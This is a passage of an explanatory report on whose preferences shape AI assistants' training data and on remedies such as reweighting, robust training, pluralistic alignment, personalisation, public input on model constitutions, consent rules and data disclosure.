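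Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £16,000 in total, which is very little by the standards of AI training. The sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone had to speak English.

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew up to 100 people at random from a group, found the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how others had rated it. In the US sample, groups of only men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than the models chosen by representative groups. A hundred White people chose better models for the population as a whole than a representative hundred did, but worse ones for people who weren't White. Smaller samples more often picked a poor model. Even the most popular model was people's favourite only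 45% of the time when they saw it beside the others, so many people would still prefer a different model from the one a perfectly representative sample chose.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection, Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Its 3,603 annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so developers can see how much people disagree. The annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Meta hired them through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so collecting data from such a broad group is expensive.

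The French government relies on volunteers instead. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the government's public website, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better conversation. The site collected more than 600,000 prompts between October 2024 and February 2026. This is a large addition to the public data in French, which makes up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The team has begun to adapt the site for other European languages, starting with Danish.

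| | PRISM | Community Alignment | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | More than 300,000 visitors |
| Judgements | 27,172 comparisons | 233,319 comparisons | More than 250,000 votes |
| Language | 99% English | 66% not English | 89% French |
| Pay | £9 an hour | $28–90 an hour | None |
| Known about each person | Detailed profile | Country, age, gender, ethnicity | Almost nothing |

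Like Arena's visitors, compar:IA's voters are self-selected. Termignon and colleagues think they lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. Young people are already well represented in chat logs, and schools also use the site heavily. A national digital-skills programme is expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Visitors may avoid questions about their work because the site publishes most conversations. To protect privacy and make taking part easy, the site requires no account and doesn't record age, job or schooling. It fills a gap in language coverage, but without those records nobody can tell whether it also fills gaps in the income and education levels represented.

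### Giving people different answers to choose from

Finding the right annotators isn't enough if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, annotators who want a religious one can't choose it.

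The polling company YouGov showed several answers to everyday requests to 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. The answers varied along the two axes of the cultural map described earlier, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. People in every country chose a wide mixture of answers. Almost all the English replies of 21 models fell on the secular and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

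Developers normally get candidate answers by running a model several times. When four answers came from separate runs, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", and the figures rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

They then trained two Llama models on PRISM's prompts with different sets of answers. GPT-4o stood in for the annotators and always chose the answer closest to one of the four kinds of values. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, training barely moved the Llama models towards the chosen values. With the deliberately varied answers, the resulting models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows that such data can teach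 a model a preference, but not that real users would like the result.

The change to data collection is only a new instruction to the model, so it takes almost no extra work. It is harder to apply to a live product, where most users see one reply. To learn which users prefer which replies, a company would have to show some of them replies they are likely to dislike.

### Reweighting the judgements a company already has

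Opinion pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by giving each person in group s the weight

w_s = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s is its share of the sample. Suppose that groups A and B each make up half the population, but A supplies 90 of 100 raters. The weights are 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for B, so each person in B counts nine times as much as each person in A.

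In this version of the dinner example, 63 of the 90 people in A prefer the answer with wine, as do 3 of the 10 in B. The last column, (Σw)² / Σw², gives the number of equally weighted raters who would be about as informative.

| Weight of a B rater relative to an A rater | Share preferring wine | Change if one B rater switches | Equivalent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 66% | 1 point | 100 |
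| 3 (partial correction) | 60% | 2.5 points | 80 |
| 9 (full correction) | 50% | 5 points | 36 |

Full correction gives the right answer on average, but it makes the result depend heavily on ten people. The 95% margin of error grows from about 9 points to 15. If one of the ten misreads the question, the mistake counts nine times. A company can limit the weights, as in the middle row, but some of the slant remains. It could avoid this tradeoff by including more people from B.

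Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied the method to training data by copying the judgements of under-represented annotators. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive. The training set had six labels per tweet from the less sensitive half and three from the more sensitive half, so they copied those three.

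Without the copies, the model's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive were worse, and the error grew as the two halves differed more. With them, its estimates were about as good as those of a model trained on a balanced set. Its accuracy at giving a plain yes or no hardly changed either way, so a company that checked only accuracy would miss both the problem and the improvement. Copying did not help the model recognise hate speech, which was rarer, except perhaps on ambiguous tweets. The simulation also favoured copying, because the two halves differed in exactly the characteristic used for the weights.

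Companies often don't know the user characteristics they would need. They generally know a user's language and country, but not income or education. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same problem with annotators. Finding the best single model for annotators who disagree may require information about who they are, which is often missing. Asking every user for their income and religion could fill this gap, but it would intrude considerably on their privacy, and many would refuse or give false answers.

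Weights also can't represent people who aren't in the data at all, such as the market trader in Kano mentioned earlier. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes planning data collection by estimating which kinds of people's judgements would most improve the training data, then spending the annotation budget on those judgements.

### Protecting the worst-served group

A company can also leave the data alone and change what training aims for. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everyone. Distributionally robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

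min over models π of max over groups g of L_g(π)

where L_g(π) is group g's average loss under model π. Recall the assistant with adjustable formality, where 480 users want 0 and 320 want 1. Ordinary training chooses 0.4, which gives losses of 0.16 for the larger group and 0.36 for the smaller. Robust training chooses 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. The average loss rises slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25.

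In that example, the choice also shrinks the gap between the groups over time. Every round, a quarter of each group now leaves and 100 people join each group, so the gap falls from 160 users to 120 and then to 90. With ordinary training, it grew to 198 in the first round. Hashimoto and colleagues used a method of this kind in their autocomplete experiment, and it kept more users of African-American English.

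Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to direct preference optimisation in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. During training, their method multiplies each group's weight by e^{η·loss}, where η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Groups with higher loss therefore gain influence, whatever their size. In simulations with two groups of equal size but different preferences, weighting by size had no effect, while the robust method reduced the worst group's error.

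They also trained Gemma-2B, a small model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The robust version did better for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Egypt and Japan appear to have started out worst even though they had more data than India or China, so giving more weight to the smallest samples would have missed them. The method also puts the group's name in the prompt. A chat company could include a user's country this way, but could rarely include their income.

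MaxMin-RLHF, from Chakraborty and colleagues, is meant to work without knowing the groups. It starts with several reward models and repeats two steps:

- It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
- It retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it.

In a test with 60 simulated users, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The method then trains the assistant to maximise

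min over groups u of (average score from u's reward model) − β · KL(π, π₀)

At each step, MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest score and changes the assistant in that group's favour. The table adds its results to the win rates described earlier, in which GPT-4 compares each trained assistant with the original model. Group A is the majority in the last column.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 |
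|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First pair, B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair, A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second pair, B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair, A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third pair, B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Group B gained 10 to 15 points over the lopsided version, and A lost at most about one point compared with its best result at any ratio. B's gain probably overstates the remedy's benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the MaxMin models on equal numbers from each group. The middle column is therefore the fairer comparison, and there B's gains are 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, a single prompt can change the score by at least 2 points.

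In an earlier test with film reviews, a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups, but a review can be both positive and short. When two groups want opposite things, satisfying one more means satisfying the other less.

Taken literally, the objective also puts the worst-off group's satisfaction ahead of everyone else's. A change that raised that group's satisfaction from 40 to 41 while lowering everyone else's from 90 to 60 would count as an improvement. Ramesh and colleagues admit that robust training can reduce average performance. They suggest a setting that balances the average against the worst case, but don't say how to choose it.

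Groups inferred from choices may also be artificial. Sixty simulated users are easy to sort when each has one of two fixed sets of tastes, but political views explain only a small part of how real people differ. Hashimoto and colleagues avoided group labels by focusing training on the examples with the highest losses. In chat data, however, those examples would include spam and careless clicks as well as data from neglected users.

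### Keeping more than one answer

All the methods so far still produce one model with one set of defaults. Pluralistic alignment tries to preserve disagreement instead of settling it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three versions of this aim with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- Showing a range of views (Overton pluralism): the model sets out the positions that people actually hold, such as expanding them widely, expanding them with exemptions or keeping cars.
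- Steering to a perspective (steerable pluralism): the user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, and the model follows that priority.
- Matching a population (distributional pluralism): if half the residents want wide expansion, the model gives that answer half the time.

Wu and Bodhwani classified 38 uses of these approaches, of which 18 were meant to match a population, 16 to steer and only 4 to show a range of views. Yet showing a range is probably the most useful of the three for someone asking an assistant about a contested issue, while matching a population mainly helps researchers simulate surveys.

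A long list of views can still be a poor one. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring both coverage, the share of people's real positions that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the listed positions that people really hold. If residents hold four positions and the model lists five, three of them real, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. Somebody also has to decide which positions count, and a reader who wanted a quick recommendation gets a longer reply.

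### Whom demographic prompting helps and hurts

The cheapest way to steer a model is to tell it whose perspective to take. A company without enough Black or Asian annotators might have a model imitate them instead. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) tested this with 23 open models and 43,402 judgements by 971 people. The task was to rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were.

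They compared each model's ratings with those of real annotators from a group, first without a profile and then with one describing the group. They scored the similarity from 0 to 1, using the same measure as OpinionQA. On a five-point scale, a change of 0.01 equals moving 4% of the answers by one point. Without a profile, the post-trained models' ratings were closest to those of White people and people with college degrees.

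A profile hardly changed these models' average score, but some groups gained and others lost. White people, men and people with college degrees gained slightly, but so did people with no more than a high-school education, which means the gains did not all go to advantaged groups. Women, Asian people, Black people and people with graduate degrees lost. The largest loss for any single characteristic was 0.033, for Black annotators. On offensiveness, their loss was 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the answers one point in the wrong direction, and the loss for Black women was 0.087.

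The next table shows why. On a scale from 0 to 1, it compares how far a group's average rating differs from the overall average with how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

| Rating and group | Real difference | Movement caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

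Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models rated the comments as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. These models already tended to rate comments as more offensive than people did, so the profiles usually moved their ratings further from people's. Larger models were no easier to steer. Base models improved for every group, which suggests that something in post-training causes the harm.

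The study covers three rating tasks in English, with about six annotators per text and no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so a newer assistant writing advice could behave differently. The result is still a good reason not to replace missing annotators with a model's imitations of them, especially since the model may be worst at imitating the groups most often missing.

### Personalisation

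Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' past ratings or stated values predicted their judgements better than their demographics did. Personalisation uses such information to adapt the assistant to one user. The simplest way is to put the information in the prompt, as when a user tells the assistant once that they don't drink.

A company can also personalise the reward model, which is how most existing methods work, according to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025). Training a separate one for every user would take far too much data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that learns a few shared scoring functions, V_1 to V_K, and a set of weights for each person n:

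r_n(y) = Σ_k w_{nk} · V_k(y)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose one function scores the answer with wine 2.2 points above the one with sweets, and another does the reverse, like the two groups of raters in the dinner example. For someone with a weight of 0.1 on the first function and 0.9 on the second, the answer with sweets scores 1.76 points higher, and the model predicts that this person will choose it 85% of the time. The developers need to learn only the weights for a new user, so a few of that user's choices may be enough.

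Even so, people who write more give the assistant more to learn from. A programmer with 500 past conversations could get replies closely tailored to their needs, while someone who tries the assistant twice on a borrowed phone gets the default replies. If advantaged groups use the assistant more, personalisation could widen the gap in how well it serves different groups, even if the shared model never changes.

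Remembering a user's preferences could also deprive the shared model of corrections. Once the assistant remembers that a user's hosts don't drink, that user stops complaining about wine suggestions, and the company loses evidence that its default is too narrow. Wu and Bodhwani warn that predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents the disagreements within a population.

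Another worry is that personalisation will isolate people by giving each an assistant that agrees with them. This probably depends on what the assistant adapts. Remembering that a user is vegan or prefers short replies won't isolate anyone, but adjusting an account of immigration to the user's politics could. Models already shift their answers when the input indicates that the user is conservative. A company could personalise tone and practical assumptions while showing everyone the same range of views on contested questions, though it would lose some of the approval users give an assistant for agreeing with them.

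### What companies are known to use

Personalisation is the clearest example of a remedy in a major product. OpenAI introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT in 2023 and memory in 2024, in announcements that Brodkey and colleagues cite. Meta has described using sampling targets for its AI characters. Claude sets out several views on some contested questions, though a company can achieve this with a written rule instead of the methods above.

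It is harder to tell whether the broader datasets reach products. Meta released Community Alignment for anyone to use, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether Meta's own assistant trains on it. The compar:IA team surveyed people who had requested its data. Of the 25 who replied, about a third mainly used it to train models, and a fifth worked for private companies. Many of the replies on the site come from models whose terms forbid training on their output, which limits how developers can use the votes.

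Published tests of robust training use research models such as Gemma-2B and Tulu2-7B. *TPO* (2026), a recent method of this type, states that the work involves no deployment. Companies may use something similar without announcing it, since they rarely publish their training objectives in detail. One reason for them not to use it is that robust training can raise the average loss, as in the formality example, and an A/B test that reported only the average would then lead them to reject the fairer version.

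## Remedies that give the public and users a say

Under all the remedies in the previous section, the company still decides whose satisfaction counts and how much. Other proposals would share that decision by letting the public help write a model's rules or letting users control what the company learns from them.

### Voting on a model's rules

Anthropic's constitutional AI trains a model using a set of written principles called a constitution. The model first revises its own answers to fit the principles. Then, during reinforcement learning, an AI system judges answers against the principles, instead of the annotators used in ordinary preference training. A public vote on the principles would therefore change which answers the AI system rewards, regardless of who uses the product.

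Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried giving the public a say in 2023. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not record it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, who are among those least likely to appear in an AI company's logs.

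Participants used a website called Polis to vote on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive entries. Software then sorted people into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement s a score for "group-aware consensus":

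GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

This multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree. Suppose 70% of participants belong to a group in which 90% agree with a statement, and the rest belong to a group in which 20% do. Overall, 69% agree, but the score is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

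*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes this process as a kind of majority rule. The formula guards against this by letting a small group block a rule it dislikes, but it is much worse at getting a minority the rules it needs. In the earlier example of the college-admissions chatbot, suppose 95% of low-income participants want a rule about mentioning financial aid, and 40% of the others agree while the rest pass. The score is 0.38 and the rule fails. The opinion groups also come from votes, so if low-income people are spread across both groups, they don't even have a veto.

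The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Both models still learned to be helpful from the same human preference data. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, but the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The difference was largest for disability, which fits the public's request for accessible answers.

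The public constitution did not change which political groups the model's opinions were closest to. On OpinionQA, the test built from Pew surveys, the public model scored 2 to 3 points lower than the other model for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for impartiality, so this result is reasonable, and it is another reason not to treat the survey score as a target.

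In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, the new constitution that now guides Claude's training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), who wrote it, thank coworkers and external reviewers. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) points out that the constitution's 79 pages never mention the public experiment, and argues that Anthropic ignored the experiment's lessons. The second claim is harder to prove, since the company could have reached some of the same principles by another route, but the public had no vote on the constitution.

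### OpenAI's survey and the large dialogues

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

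The 80% figure is weak evidence of whether the rules suit everyone. It could mean that each person agreed 80% of the time, or that 80% of people always agreed and the rest never did. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the written rules.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant. It also said that the more authority a rule had, the less likely a change to it was to succeed. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override, even though having a say in advance matters most for those rules.

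The procedure was similar in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments gives final approval. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback.

Other exercises have reached more people but are further from the training process. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project held six rounds of its Global Dialogues with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. Participants discussed AI with the help of AI facilitation and translation, and the organisers looked for views shared across different groups and for minority concerns. AI companies can submit their own questions, as the organisation's *Global Dialogues* explains. The organisation lists Meta and Cohere among those that used the results,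 but does not name a model or rule that changed because of them.

The project's work on testing may do more for people missing from the logs. In India, it worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, which pays people for small data tasks. Workers wrote and assessed more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages on health, farming, education and law. A company could use such a test to find that its model gives bad advice to Telugu-speaking farmers, even if none of them has ever opened its app, but nothing obliges the company to fix the problem.

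Meta has sponsored public forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* involved 503 people in India and the United States, along with Microsoft and four other companies. A later forum on AI wearables had 319 American participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). A control group answered the same surveys before and after the discussions but didn't take part in them, so the organisers could separate the effect of deliberating from other changes in opinion.

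Anthropic instead had an AI interview Claude users. *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers people in 159 countries and 70 languages, and the company says the interviews help shape how it builds Claude. The sample is unusually international but leaves out everyone who doesn't use Claude, so it can correct for skew in who gives ratings but not for skew in who uses the product.

### Who keeps the final word

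In each of these exercises, the company kept the final decision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. Americans may want companies to go further. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1969 scale of citizen participation on which consultation counts as "tokenism" if those in power need not act on it. The paper proposes that a joint committee of developers and citizens maintain a constitution for a publicly run national model, with Denmark as the example. The committee would mark each rule as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). Contested rules, which the group-aware score drops, would keep the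 minority's wording beside the majority's, so outsiders could see if the same group's wording always came second.

They tested the process only in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. With developers holding half the seats, the committee kept out most harmful rules until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, almost every rule that passed was typically harmful. The simulation assumed that every developer was honest, so it provides little evidence about the risk that a company might pack the committee or ignore it. Even when everyone was honest, the committee fell behind, with an average of 465 items still waiting at the end.

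AI agents could let many more people take part in AI policy decisions by speaking for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion, by sending an agent that had interviewed them, and by giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

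In almost 6,000 further discussions with simulated people, an agent moved the budget closer to what its person wanted if that person had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had the least. If people brought their own agents, those who could pay for a better model or knew how to instruct it might have more influence. Using agents to remedy unequal influence could then reproduce it, unless the organisers gave everyone the same agent.

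In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would decide how fast AI should advance, not what models say. According to Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, a US law that dictated the contents of a model's constitution would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A company could still bind itself, for instance by promising to adopt every public proposal above a set score or to publish its reasons for refusing.

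### Asking before training

Users can influence training more directly by deciding whether a company may use their conversations. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require companies to get permission in advance, and they want shorter, standardised notices where people make the choice. For example, a company could state beside the thumbs-up button that a rating may share the whole conversation.

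By their account, the law in 2025 required much less than this. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent is one, but every company in the study that mentioned the regulation relied on "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data for its business without asking first, if this does not seriously harm people's rights. European authorities have rejected that argument before, in the case of Clearview AI, which collected facial data without consent.

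The United States had no general federal privacy law. California's law, the broadest of any state's, gave residents the right to have their data corrected or deleted and to limit the use of sensitive information, but did not prohibit companies from collecting it. A separate California law on training data, due to take effect in 2026, requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce. Federal regulators have some power to act after the fact and have made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it, though none of the three was a large developer of language models.

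The companies argue that training on user data by default benefits everyone. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it said that users' data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and make its misuse filters less likely to flag harmless conversations. Microsoft also points to the value of varied conversations. King and colleagues argue that leaving a default setting unchanged is not informed consent. They criticise OpenAI's label for the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", as an appeal to guilt, and note that the companies promote the benefits without setting out the risks. Apple says that it does not train on user data.

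The companies' best argument is about variety, because asking users first could make the data less representative. In a hypothetical example with invented response rates, groups A and B have 1,000 users each.

| Rule | Contributors from A | Contributors from B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is on unless the user refuses | 900 | 950 | 49% |
| Training is off unless the user volunteers | 100 | 40 | 71% |
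| Every user must choose, with nothing preselected | 600 | 500 | 55% |

The problem in the second row comes mostly from people who never see the setting. Requiring everyone to choose restores most of the balance, and the company still gets users' real consent. If Anthropic published the results of its 2025 choice screen by country, others could replace these invented rates with actual ones.

### Data strikes

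Users could also withhold their data together, in what supporters call a data strike, to press a company for better terms or a better model. The earlier example of an assistant with adjustable formality shows a difficulty. The 480 users in group A want a setting of 0, and the 320 in group B want 1. In this case, the strikers keep using the assistant but withhold their data.

| Who withholds data | Setting | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
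|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Half of B | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Half of A | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Half of each group | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

When half of B strikes, the assistant gets much worse for B and better for A, but the average loss rises by only about 9%. A minority that strikes alone therefore hurts itself far more than the company. If equal fractions of both groups strike, the setting doesn't change.

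Real systems also need a certain amount of data to work well, which this example leaves out. If chat assistants behave like the search engine Cliqz, a broad strike would mainly affect people with unusual requests. Old chats would not protect Meta for long, because its reward model for AI characters quickly went out of date. However, Meta could pay annotators to fill part of the gap. A strike probably works best as a threat by a large, organised group with a specific demand, such as a public record of whose data the company uses.

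### What companies could disclose

The yes-or-no answer in the European Union's training summaries is not enough to test whether user data favours advantaged groups. Outsiders would need at least the following for each model generation:

- how many user conversations went into each stage of training, by country, language and type of account
- the same breakdown for ratings, with the number of people who gave them
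- the share of users who refused training, by country
- the countries, languages and education of the annotators.

Separate figures for conversations and ratings would show how much a company's choice of signal matters, as it did in the earlier example of shares.

Existing studies show that companies can produce most of this without exposing anyone. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use relied on automatic classification and a minimum group size of 100. Anthropic's June 2026 report gives monthly totals separately for chat and for its programming interface. That year, Anthropic also let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR analyse about 250,000 conversations through a privacy-preserving tool. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, and its own confidential information. It could not block findings because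 they were inconvenient.

Those studies describe only how people use the models. The same tool could probably describe the conversations a company selects for training, but the company might consider that selection confidential. An outside auditor could avoid revealing the training recipe by publishing only the totals above.

Minimum group sizes also hide the people this report is most concerned with. If a language appears in 50 training conversations a month, a threshold of 100 removes it from every monthly table, though a yearly table would show 600. But lower thresholds risk revealing personal information. If a company published the education levels of 51 annotators in a small country, and then of the remaining 50 after one had left, readers could work out that person's education by subtracting the second set of figures from the first.

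### Privacy against representation

These remedies have conflicting aims. Users who refuse to have their data used for training gain privacy, but the next model learns nothing from their corrections. Reweighting the data to correct for missing groups requires personal details that many people would rather not give.

Even sensible privacy measures can hide the reasons for users' feedback. King and colleagues recommend that companies remove personal information from chats by default, including health data. Suppose a model suggests bringing wine to a dinner, and the user rejects the suggestion because the hosts are Muslim. If a filter deletes the reason, the training data show only that someone disliked the suggestion, and the hosts' religion becomes hidden context. A better filter would remove names and addresses but keep the religion, although in a small town that detail may be enough to identify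 the family.

For describing a group, a company doesn't need to know the truth about any individual. Survey researchers have long used a method called randomised response. To estimate how many raters have low incomes, the company asks each one to toss a coin in private. After heads, the person answers honestly. After tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If p is the true share and y is the share who say "yes", then

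y = p/2 + 1/4, so p = 2y − 1/2

If 35% say "yes", the company estimates that the true share is 20%, and no single "yes" reveals much about the person who gave it. This method is less precise than asking directly, so at that level the company needs nearly six times as many respondents to get an equally precise estimate. People who distrust the company may also refuse to take part or ignore the coin.

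A company could learn from this that poorer users are missing from its ratings, but not which ratings to count more heavily. To find that out, it could pay a separate group of people who agree to share both their background and their judgements, as the PRISM study did. Everyone else could then keep their conversations private, and their group would still be represented. But paid participants answer the questions they are given, and people who ask an assistant about a debt or a diagnosis in private may never raise the subject in a study.
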